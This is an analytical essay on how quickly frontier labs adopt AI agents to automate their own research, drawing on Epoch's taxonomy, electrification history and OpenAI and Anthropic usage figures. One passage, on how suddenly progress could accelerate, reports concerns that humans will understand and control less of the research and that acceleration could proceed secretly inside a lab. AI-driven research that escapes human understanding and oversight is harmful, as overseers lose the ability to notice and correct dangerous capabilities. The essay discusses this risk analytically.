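# Automating AI Research Inside Frontier Labs as a Problem of Organizational Adoption

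## Research automation as an adoption problem

Automating AI research and development means using AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. It mainly concerns frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Staff at these labs hand tasks to agents, AI systems that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a compute cluster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that frontier labs already use their best models, often before releasing them publicly, to build better ones.

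Before an agent that can do a research task changes how a lab does research, somebody has to give it access to the code and the cluster, choose which tasks to hand over, and find a way to tell good output from bad. These steps are part of adoption, the process by which an organization makes a new technology part of how it works. Adoption can lag well behind access to the technology, which raises the question of how long it takes for an agent's ability to do a research task to change the lab's research.

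### Capability, adoption and physical limits

Suppose a lab gives its researchers agents, but its models improve no faster than before. One explanation is that the agents lack the capability to do the work. They would fail even with the right code, data and instructions, and only a better model would help.

Another explanation is that the agents could do the work but the lab has not organized itself to use them. For example, the documentation may be out of date, nobody may have granted the agents the permissions they need, or every result may wait a week for a reviewer. This is an adoption limit, and the lab could remove it without changing the model. Finally, even if the agents are good and the lab is well organized, physical limits may still slow the research. The main one is compute, since experiments may have to queue for the same chips. Electricity and the time a large training run takes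 are others.

People disagree about whether a given failure reflects a capability limit or an adoption limit. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Those who expect fast progress blame poor software tooling, which is closer to an adoption limit, and predict that performance will jump once the tooling improves.

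The usual kinds of evidence also reflect different limits. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, mostly measure capability. Toner and colleagues treat them as leading indicators because capabilities come before adoption, and treat information about a company's internal AI use as a trailing indicator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) similarly says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Such evidence reflects both capability and adoption, and the pace at which a lab's models improve reflects compute as well.

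### One improvement, from idea to training run

Breaking research into tasks makes it easier to see where the limits apply. Economists who study automation usually do this with O\*NET, a United States database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. O\*NET is far too coarse for AI research. One of its tasks for computer research scientists is to analyze problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, each with its own inputs and outputs. Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, drew the list from a literature review and brainstorming and calls it a first attempt. Envisioning's summary of the scheme lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

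One example project can illustrate all of them. Suppose a lab wants its next model to handle long documents more cheaply. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text to the others, and the computation it requires grows steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention saves money by computing only some of those relations. Owen (2024) used a similar example in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asking eight researchers what it would mean if an agent could do a sparse-attention task.

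In the Decide phase, a researcher picks the problem and judges that attention has room for improvement. An agent can read the published work, pull up the lab's own earlier attempts and draft a shortlist of ideas with rough costs. But it can use those attempts only if it can find them, and some of what a lab knows about its failed experiments is probably in chat threads or somebody's memory. A lab's legibility to agents is the degree to which they can find, read, run and test what they need. Managers also have to decide how much compute an agent's idea can get relative to a senior researcher's. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio of compute spent on human-designed and AI-designed experiments as a sign of how far a lab's leaders trust the agents' research taste, meaning their judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing.

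In the design stage, the researcher turns the idea into an experiment by choosing which relations the model will skip, which existing model to compare against, how large a test model to train and what result would count as success. An agent can propose variants and point out misleading comparisons, but the lab has to state things that experienced people leave unstated, such as how much accuracy it would give up for a given saving. Design is also harder because results can change with scale. One of Owen's interviewees noted that some training methods never worked on small models and now work at very large scale, so a small pilot may lead the lab to reject a good idea.

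Building took most of the researchers' hours when Owen interviewed them. They described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as equally important but slow, even for senior people with management duties. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention and thought an agent that could do such work would automate 60% of his time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Those guesses date from August 2024, and agents have since become much better at coding. Toner and colleagues identify engineering, especially coding, as one of the areas where AI gives researchers the most value. To use a coding agent, a lab needs tests that the agent can run by itself, a safe place to run those tests, and a way to review far more code than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human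 code review became the constraint at Anthropic once the company's model Claude was producing more of the code, an example of Amdahl's law (when one step gets faster, the next slowest step limits the whole process).

Epoch divides the work of running experiments into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the systems that serve users reliable. Monitoring means watching a training run, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. An agent can plausibly do much of this, at any hour. The obstacle is deciding what the lab should let it do without asking, since an agent that may restart a job can also waste a large block of cluster time. Physical limits also matter most at this stage. If agents make it easy to write ten variants of an experiment where a researcher used to write two, the cluster still has the same capacity to run them. Owen's interviewees had already pointed to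 the compute that agents would need if they ran their own experiments.

Analyze is harder to hand over than it looks. Agents can plot results, compare them with the baseline and repeat a run with different random seeds, but a researcher may not know whether to trust what they report. If an agent reports that sparse attention hurt accuracy, one interviewee asked, should he conclude that the method does not work, "or do you think that it's just the agent made a mistake?" Another said the worst bugs are those where the code throws no error but the numbers are wrong. A lab that delegates analysis therefore needs a way to verify that code works or that a result is true, and verification has to take less effort than redoing the work. Until the lab has one, a careful researcher will repeat much of the agent's work and save little time.

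In the last phase, Communicate, the researcher writes up the result and convinces the people in charge of the next large training run. An agent can draft the memo. Epoch raises the possibility that some of this work will disappear, since AI systems may be able to share results without a memo of key takeaways. But as long as people decide what goes into the large run, they need an account they can follow and time to read it before deciding. If they approve, the lab tests the change at larger scale and the cycle starts again with more money at stake. Epoch deliberately split some judgements of taste, including whether to scale up a particular training recipe, into finer tasks because people disagree about how automation will affect such judgements.

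### Levels of automation

Epoch also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems automate. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026. In press accounts of Anthropic's figures, the ratings appear as AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level".

| Level | Epoch's name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with a lookup, some brainstorming or the polish of a write-up |
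| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

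The distinction between AL3 and AL4 currently matters most. Suppose a researcher is studying sparse attention. At AL3, she tells an agent which pattern to implement, reads the code, notices that it will fail on very long inputs and explains how to fix it. She then asks for the training settings separately, combines them with the code and launches the run herself. At AL4, she gives the agent a compute budget and asks it to find out whether sparse attention can cut the cost of processing long documents by a third without losing accuracy. The agent chooses the patterns, writes and tests the code, runs small experiments, discards the patterns that fail and makes a recommendation. She checks on its work twice, redirects it once, and accepts or rejects the result. At AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, the system would itself identify the problem, work out what to do,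 and develop, test and deploy a solution.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to the company's own research, and Mint reports that the share at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Epoch acknowledges that its own ratings are quite subjective. Because Anthropic built its measure from internal work records, a low rating can mean either that the agent is not good enough or that the team has not changed how it works. The scale also rates tasks one at a time, so it does not capture delays between them, which could take up most of a project's time even if every task were at AL4. Epoch also warns that future systems might improve AI in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

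### Two expectations

On one view, labs will face the same delays as other organizations, and faster coding will mostly lengthen the queues at other stages of their work. Labs have old code, review queues, contested budgets and managers with habits. New technology has generally been slow to benefit firms, because it yields little until they have also invested in new tools, skills and procedures. What agents do well so far may also be a poor guide to how they will handle other tasks. Participants in the Georgetown workshop who expected slower progress thought that the tasks AI is now taking over could be unusually easy to delineate, describe and assess, so that quick progress on them would only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner. Some of the remaining tasks may be hard to delegate however skilled the agent is. Owen's interviewees mentioned that researchers need to know the details of an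 implementation closely, and a person who hands the implementation over loses some of that familiarity. Human researchers may also keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, a pattern that Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie.

People who expect fast adoption point to how labs differ from ordinary firms. A lab builds its own tools, uses them before anyone outside does and can train the next version on its own sort of work, whereas an ordinary firm buys a tool designed for somebody else and waits for the vendor to fix it. Toner and colleagues describe two advantages. Lab researchers know the models well enough to choose tasks that suit them, and AI research is the use the developers know best, so they naturally tailor new models to it. Labs are also well placed to collect data on how frontier research gets done. Competition gives them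 a strong reason to hurry, and the workshop report predicts that they will automate as fast as they can even if they dislike some of the effects. Agents can also help labs reorganize their work. One lab employee at the workshop was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. An agent may also be able to write a missing test suite or a usable record of old experiments.

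Both sides can accept that friction exists but disagree about how long it lasts relative to the time between model generations. A six-month reorganization is a minor delay if agents improve slowly, but a serious one if a stronger model arrives every three months and changes which arrangement works best. Fast adoption also would not determine how far progress goes. In one scenario from the workshop, labs automate more and more of their research, but capabilities still level off early because the research yields too little per unit of compute and other inputs to keep the improvement compounding.

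### How suddenly progress could accelerate

The time labs take to absorb advances in their agents affects how much warning anyone would get before research speeds up. If each advance takes years to absorb, research speeds up gradually and signs have time to appear, for instance in hiring or in the size of the tasks that staff delegate. If it takes weeks, a jump in what agents can do increases the pace of research almost at once. A slow start could also end abruptly. Agents might improve for a year while human review limits the pace of research. If a lab then found a reliable way to check their work automatically, it would gain the benefit of several model generations together, and the acceleration would be later but steeper than it would have been without the delay.

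The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely extreme scenarios are, but broadly agreed that these scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now. One concern is that people will understand and control less of the research as AI takes over more of it. Another is that faster research will leave them less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Research could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few outward effects until the company deployed the resulting systems externally.

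None of this requires full automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Epoch also allows for this possibility in a note to its taxonomy. In November 2026, a further METR assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer. He wrote that the speed of the acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", and that outsiders have difficulty judging it because most of the research happens within the labs.

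## Why new technology pays off slowly inside most firms

The expectation that labs will adopt agents slowly rests largely on economic history. In the late 1980s, many economists were puzzled that productivity was growing so little while microelectronics and other technologies advanced quickly. The economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compared this puzzle with the early decades of the dynamo, or electric generator, when electric power spread slowly. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that around 1900, some twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories.

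### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts from the shafts drove the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

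Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most began by replacing the engine with a motor and keeping everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. Owners already had the shafts and knew their faults, so changing only the power source was a cheap improvement.

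During the 1890s some manufacturers went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady ran perhaps 40 shops this way with 43 motors. An owner could shut down one department while the others kept working, and could place machines that performed related operations together. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine and no overhead shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, and cranes could travel overhead. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive made single-storey factories practical and let owners alter one department without stopping the rest.

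An owner who judged electric motors by their effect on his coal bill would have badly underrated them. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but power accounted for only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. The larger gains came from moving work through the factory faster. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers.

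All this took more than forty years. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up less than 5% of factory drive capacity in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine turned its old line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Cheap electricity from regional utilities also came only after 1914, and depended on changes in regulation and finance. Productivity rose quickly once a good investment climate encouraged manufacturers to build new plants. Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by more than 5% a year in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades.

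David and Wright attribute that surge to the combination of electrification and a changed labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to prices rose to 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and staff stayed longer.

The history also doesn't show clearly what manufacturers lost while they were adapting. In the productivity series that Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. More than half of the fall came before 1899, when hardly any factory machinery ran on electricity, so adapting to electricity probably doesn't explain most of it. The episode is better evidence of how long reorganization can take than of how much manufacturers lose during it.

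### Co-invention and the J-curve

An organization that buys computers still has to invent a way of using them, with new programs, new procedures and a different division of jobs. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called this work co-invention in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), a study of large organizations deciding whether to move from mainframes to networks of smaller computers. Co-invention is slow because it depends on the details of the buyer's business, so the vendor cannot supply it ready-made. Organizations with elaborate business systems found co-invention hardest and tended to keep their mainframes longer.

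Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in 1995, in a passage that David and Wright quote, that a general-purpose technology (one useful across much of the economy) mostly opens up opportunities, and users must work out the solutions themselves. Improving the technology therefore makes users' own research and development more productive. By this reasoning, a better computer gives a firm more reason to redesign its work.

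*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains how such redesign affects productivity statistics. When a firm pays its staff to reorganize processes, retrain colleagues and clean up data, the work has lasting value. But the accounts record the wages and no matching output, so measured productivity falls. Years later the reorganized firm produces more, and because the accounts never recorded the reorganization as capital, measured productivity overstates the improvement. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, like the letter J. After adjusting American data for the intangible investment that goes with computer hardware and software, the paper estimates that total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

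The J-curve originally described a flaw in measurement. A firm in the dip is still producing, but part of its output is not measured. For a research lab, the dip is also real in one sense, because people who are rebuilding tools are not running experiments.

### How long a rebuild takes to pay for itself

A hypothetical research group has 100 units of labour, each producing one unit of research a month. It assigns 20 of them for 12 months to making its code, tests and documents usable by agents. Output falls to 80 units a month, so the group loses 20 × 12 = 240 units of research. If the whole group is then 1.5 times as productive, it produces 150 units a month, 50 more than before. It recovers the loss in 240 ÷ 50 = 4.8 months, almost 17 months after the preparation began.

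More generally, if a group diverts a share *s* of its labour for *T* months and afterwards works *g* times as productively, the recovery takes

*R* = *sT* / (*g* − 1) months.

With the numbers above, *R* is 0.4 times the length of the rebuild. Shortening the rebuild to 3 months cuts the loss to 60 unit-months and the recovery to 1.2 months, so the group is ahead after little more than four months. But if the 12-month rebuild made the group only 1.1 times as productive, the group would need another two years after the rebuild to make up the lost output.

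Repeated rebuilding changes the result more than any of this. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and the old tools do not work with it. A group that needs 3 months to rebuild produces 80 a month while rebuilding and 150 a month afterward, for an average of 115. A group that needs 12 months never finishes before the next model arrives, so its manager would do better not to start. But if the old tools keep working with new models while 20 people build the next set, the other 80 people produce 120 a month, which is 20% more than the whole group produced without agents, even though rebuilding never stops.

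| Length of rebuild | How often | Monthly output afterwards | Time to recover the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Once | 150 | 4.8 months |
| 3 months | Once | 150 | 1.2 months |
| 3 months | From scratch every 6 months | 115 on average | 1.2 months |
| 12 months | From scratch every 6 months | 80 | Never |
| 12 months | Continuously, while the old tools keep working | 120 | 12 months |

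The example understates the early gains because it delays all the benefit until the rebuild is complete. A group that fixed its most-used code first would start gaining within weeks. However, the example overstates the gains overall because it treats research as a product of labour alone and leaves out the limit on compute.

### Ordinary firms in 2026

McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes was flat at 37%.

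The J-curve predicts roughly this pattern for the early years of a technology, but the same pattern would appear if the agents were not much use to these companies. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from a single survey, because any firm with no return on its investment can claim to be in the dip. Better evidence would come from following firms for several years and checking whether those that reorganized most gained most.

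### Narayanan and Kapoor on invention and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who work on AI at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the idea that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods and capabilities such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those into products such as an AI code editor. Diffusion is the process by which the products come into use. They divide diffusion into early adoption, in which individuals learn what a tool is good for, and adaptation, in which organizations, laws and norms change in response to the technology.

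Each stage has its own speed limits. In his slides on the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the gap between a model and a product with the bar exam, which AI can pass although lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. People then need time to learn to use the product. He cites an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. His example of organizational change is the electrification of factories. He also thinks slow adoption holds back innovation, because AI now has to learn from being used. He gives the example of self-driving cars, where this took decades.

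AI can pay off slowly without its capabilities stalling. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow and gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore objected when readers took GPT-5's disappointing reception as support for their view.

A lab that automates its own research fits this scheme awkwardly because it is its own customer. One could argue that its research teams will still need to adapt, as a bank's departments do. But Narayanan and Kapoor give different reasons for doubting explosive progress. In the guide, they say that AI improving its own design would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems.

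*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology, reports a Princeton-led test of agents on the research questions of unpublished papers. The article emphasizes that the agents lacked the judgement for open-ended work. Even if agents acquire it, the article argues, progress may be limited by compute, the need to collect data from real-world experiments, or obstacles that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing research. In that case, by Amdahl's law, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that agents can do would speed up the whole process only a little.

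Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that in some work, agents can easily check whether they have met the goal, and that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient. The essay makes no argument about how labs are organized, so it does not by itself show that labs will be slow to reorganize.

### Arguments about the labs themselves

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, comes closer to an organizational argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he thinks friction will keep long-run progress closer to linear than exponential. A self-improvement loop accelerates only if each round yields more than the last and little is lost to friction, and he expects the losses to grow as labs add compute and agents.

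Lambert argues in part that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers balance many goals at once and make separate ideas work together. He recalls that AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his own job.

Lambert argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but he doubts that many could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. The agents also tend to propose similar solutions because they are similar to one another, so each extra one adds less. The pace of research then depends on the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments. The dependence on top researchers is partly an organizational limit, since a lab could let agents set more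 of each other's tasks, and partly a limit of capability, since the agents' judgement would have to be good enough.

Lambert looks more directly at life inside a lab than the other authors do, but his only purely organizational point is about internal politics. People at the top of a lab decide which projects get compute, and he expects them to keep doing so however good the models become. The local optimizations that agents make today cost less than $1 million a day, and he thinks labs are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run experiments end to end. But he says this friction is not substantial, and he puts most of the weight on other factors.

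Researchers' own accounts support this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One lab researcher called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since models can already generate plenty.

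Field and colleagues do not list old code, permissions or management habits among the constraints, but this omission is only weak evidence that these things do not matter. The interviewers asked about the path to automated research and its risks, so nobody had to consider how a lab would rearrange its work. People also often overlook the procedures they follow every day, and in late 2025 labs had delegated much less to agents than they have since.

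Most participants at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automation through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Lab researchers said they were confident because they had seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate, and some lab staff acknowledged that firm believers in automation are more likely to join a lab. The sample cannot settle who is right, because it was not random and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

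### From buildings to software

Sound buildings and working shafts delayed electrification longest, and a lab does not have to replace either. A factory owner had to write them off to get the full benefit of electric motors, so it made sense to wait. A lab can rewrite its code while researchers go on using the old version, try the new arrangement on one team, and reverse it if it fails. Other teams can copy a good set of tests with very little work. Agents can also do some of the rewriting, whereas electric motors could not help redesign a factory.

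These differences suggest that a lab's rebuild should take months where a factory's took decades, but it would still involve a loss. In the worked example, that loss comes from people's time, so it doesn't depend on having buildings. Old code, like an old factory, can also still be serviceable. If a training system works, a manager with a model to finish has a reason to leave it alone, even when agents struggle to use it. A lab's age and size may matter too, since new factories designed for electricity avoided much of the cost of conversion.

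Co-invention applies more fully to AI labs. Electrification took so long partly because manufacturers did not know what motors were good for. They first saw them as a substitute for the steam engine, later as a way to run departments separately, and only after that as a reason to lay out the factory differently. A lab could repeat the mistake by giving agents the tasks it used to give junior engineers and leaving planning, review and compute allocation unchanged. It would not learn what to do differently by rewriting its code. But it can try a new way of working within weeks, much faster than a factory owner who might put up one or two buildings in a lifetime.

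Hours saved on coding, like savings on the coal bill, are easy to count, but the larger gain may come from work that was impractical before, such as trying many more variants of an idea. A lab that judged agents by hours saved could miss this and reorganize too little. People's roles also have to change with the technology. David and Wright note that unit drive gave individual workers more discretion, and that employers valued reliable, long-serving staff more because electrified plants were more vulnerable to disruption. Such shifts in roles depend on habits and trust, which do not necessarily change faster when the technology is software.

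Electrification is a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months, while its users are still adapting to it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's reasoning implies that each better model makes further redesign worthwhile, so a lab would always be partway through a rebuild, as in the last row of the table. But a better model may also work despite the untidy code and missing documentation that made the previous one fail. Some of the redesign may then become unnecessary, whereas factories still had to be rearranged to get the full value of an improved motor. If this second effect is stronger, the dip should get shallower with each generation of models, and a lab would lose little by delaying some of its rebuilding.

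## How quickly frontier labs have taken up their own agents

Frontier labs build the agents they use, which may spare them many of the delays that other firms face. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made a version of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in February 2026. He argued that the major American labs had already begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. He expected each lab's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents.

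Ball thinks AI research is mostly a search for many small efficiency gains, and that much of this search is software engineering, which models already do well. He imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 investigate new ones. Agents would give the 800 far more capacity to search, although there may be few gains left to find. Agents rarely have great ideas themselves, but they could test those of the 200. Like Lambert, Ball expects labs to keep allocating compute through internal politics as long as it is scarce.

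This explains why agents suit the work, but not why a lab would take them up faster than a bank would. The case for unusually fast adoption combines six claims, any of which could fail while the others held:

- Lab staff can judge the tool and repair it. When an agent fails, they can change its instructions, its software or its training. If this matters much, technical staff should take up agents faster than lawyers at the same lab who have the same access.
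- A lab has no procurement to go through, whereas a bank has to choose a vendor, negotiate a contract and complete a security review. Heavy use within weeks of an agent becoming available would support this claim.
- Staff get unreleased models first. The evidence to look for is a rise in use or output when a new model arrives inside the lab, before customers have it.
- Labs give their staff large budgets for tokens, the small pieces of text by which they meter and price a model's work. If budgets matter, teams with bigger allowances should delegate more, and a lab that started charging its teams for tokens would see them cut back.
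- Rivals force the pace. Banks have rivals too, so the useful evidence would be that labs under heavy competitive pressure adopt faster than similar labs under less, or that a lab speeds up after a rival overtakes it.
- Users sit beside the tool's developers and can get a problem fixed the same day. To test this, one could compare the lab that makes an agent with an equally skilled company that licenses it.

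### Spending and running time at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed record a lab has published of its own use of coding agents. In January, the median researcher used them modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) per day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

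Most of the rise in OpenAI researchers' daily spending on agents came after July. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reads OpenAI's chart as showing $14 a day for the median researcher in late March, and Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* gives $162 for July. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, gives October figures of $2,400 at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures.

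| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | 90th percentile relative to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | About 12 times |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | About 7 times |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | About 10 times |

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 per researcher. But this figure is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and The Rundown AI points out that those prices do not show what the company pays to run the models. Spending can also rise without any extra work being done if researchers switch to a more expensive model. The August figure may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, because OpenAI updated its methods for the November report.

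Agent use can also be measured by running time, which does not depend on prices. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and divides by eight to get "agent-workdays". Before June, agents across the research organization ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an account of the November update, reports a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% at least sixteen.

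eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, which several agents can accumulate side by side during one human workday. It does not mean that agents did three days' worth of a person's research. Suppose a researcher starts four agents on the same bug, each runs for six hours, and only one finds it. That is three agent-workdays for one fix. A faster model might find the bug in an hour, and the measure would then fall even though the agents had improved. Counts of agents have a similar problem. OpenAI includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle parts of its task, so one request from a researcher can add several to the count.

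A survey gives a better indication of how much users value the agents. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. Giving up 30% of compute is a lot, since researchers often name it as their main constraint. But the choice was hypothetical, and a team that has arranged its work around agents would find their sudden removal disruptive even if the agents had added only a little to its output.

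### Experiments and requests for help

Spending and running time would rise even if agents only produced more text and code, so OpenAI also reports how many experiments its researchers run. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the series began in January 2025. It rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

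It is hard to separate the effect of agents from the effect of additional compute. Suppose a lab doubles its compute and each researcher runs twice as many experiments. The agents may have contributed nothing, or much of the new compute might have sat idle without agents to write and launch the additional experiments. Dividing experiments by compute would not settle this, since agents may make it easy to run many small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Comparing teams that received similar increases in compute but took up agents at different times would help more.

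A drop in requests for help at OpenAI is a smaller piece of evidence, but a more convincing sign that work has changed. Researchers there use an internal channel to ask other teams for technical help, and Finance.ua reports that daily requests have more than halved since January. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them so that its members could improve their systems. Better infrastructure could explain some of the decline, but colleagues told OpenAI that the agents are especially good at this kind of troubleshooting.

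OpenAI also sorted the tokens its coding agents produce into Epoch's six categories of research work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest category, and high-level planning remained a minimal share. Planning would probably account for few tokens in any case, because a decision about which project to fund may take far fewer tokens than a routine program.

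### Why some researchers use ten times as much as others

The large gap between the median and the 90th percentile in October comes from differences in how much work researchers give their agents, not in whether they use them. Two-thirds of researchers run four or more agents at once, so the median researcher is already a heavy user by outside standards.

Part of the difference probably comes from people's jobs. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. A manager who spends the day in meetings has less to delegate to agents than someone running hundreds of small training experiments.

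The agents are also much better at some tasks than at others. In OpenAI's November breakdown, they succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A researcher who monitors training runs can therefore hand over most of that work, while a colleague on the serving team would spend much of the day fixing the agents' code. Their spending on agents would differ greatly even if they were equally enthusiastic and skilled.

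Differences in habit could produce the same gap. Someone who has learned to split a project into sixteen parallel tasks may use agents ten times as much as an equally able colleague who still directs one or two. Daily figures could also exaggerate lasting differences, because a person's use may jump on the day of a large batch of experiments and drop back the next day.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by comparing people in the same role over several months. If most of the gap disappears, use is uneven mainly because the models are better at some roles' work than others, and better models will narrow the gap. If the gap remains, the lab has an adoption problem, and could gain from spreading its heaviest users' methods now, without waiting for a better model. It would also need to know whether those users get proportionately more done, since an extra $20,000 a day may buy good research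 or many near-identical attempts at the same problem.

The published figures show no steady trend towards or away from equality. The gap in dollars widened throughout, and OpenAI says its heaviest users are pulling further ahead. But the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median fell in September and rose in October, ending slightly below its August level.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

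Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The company also reports that code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

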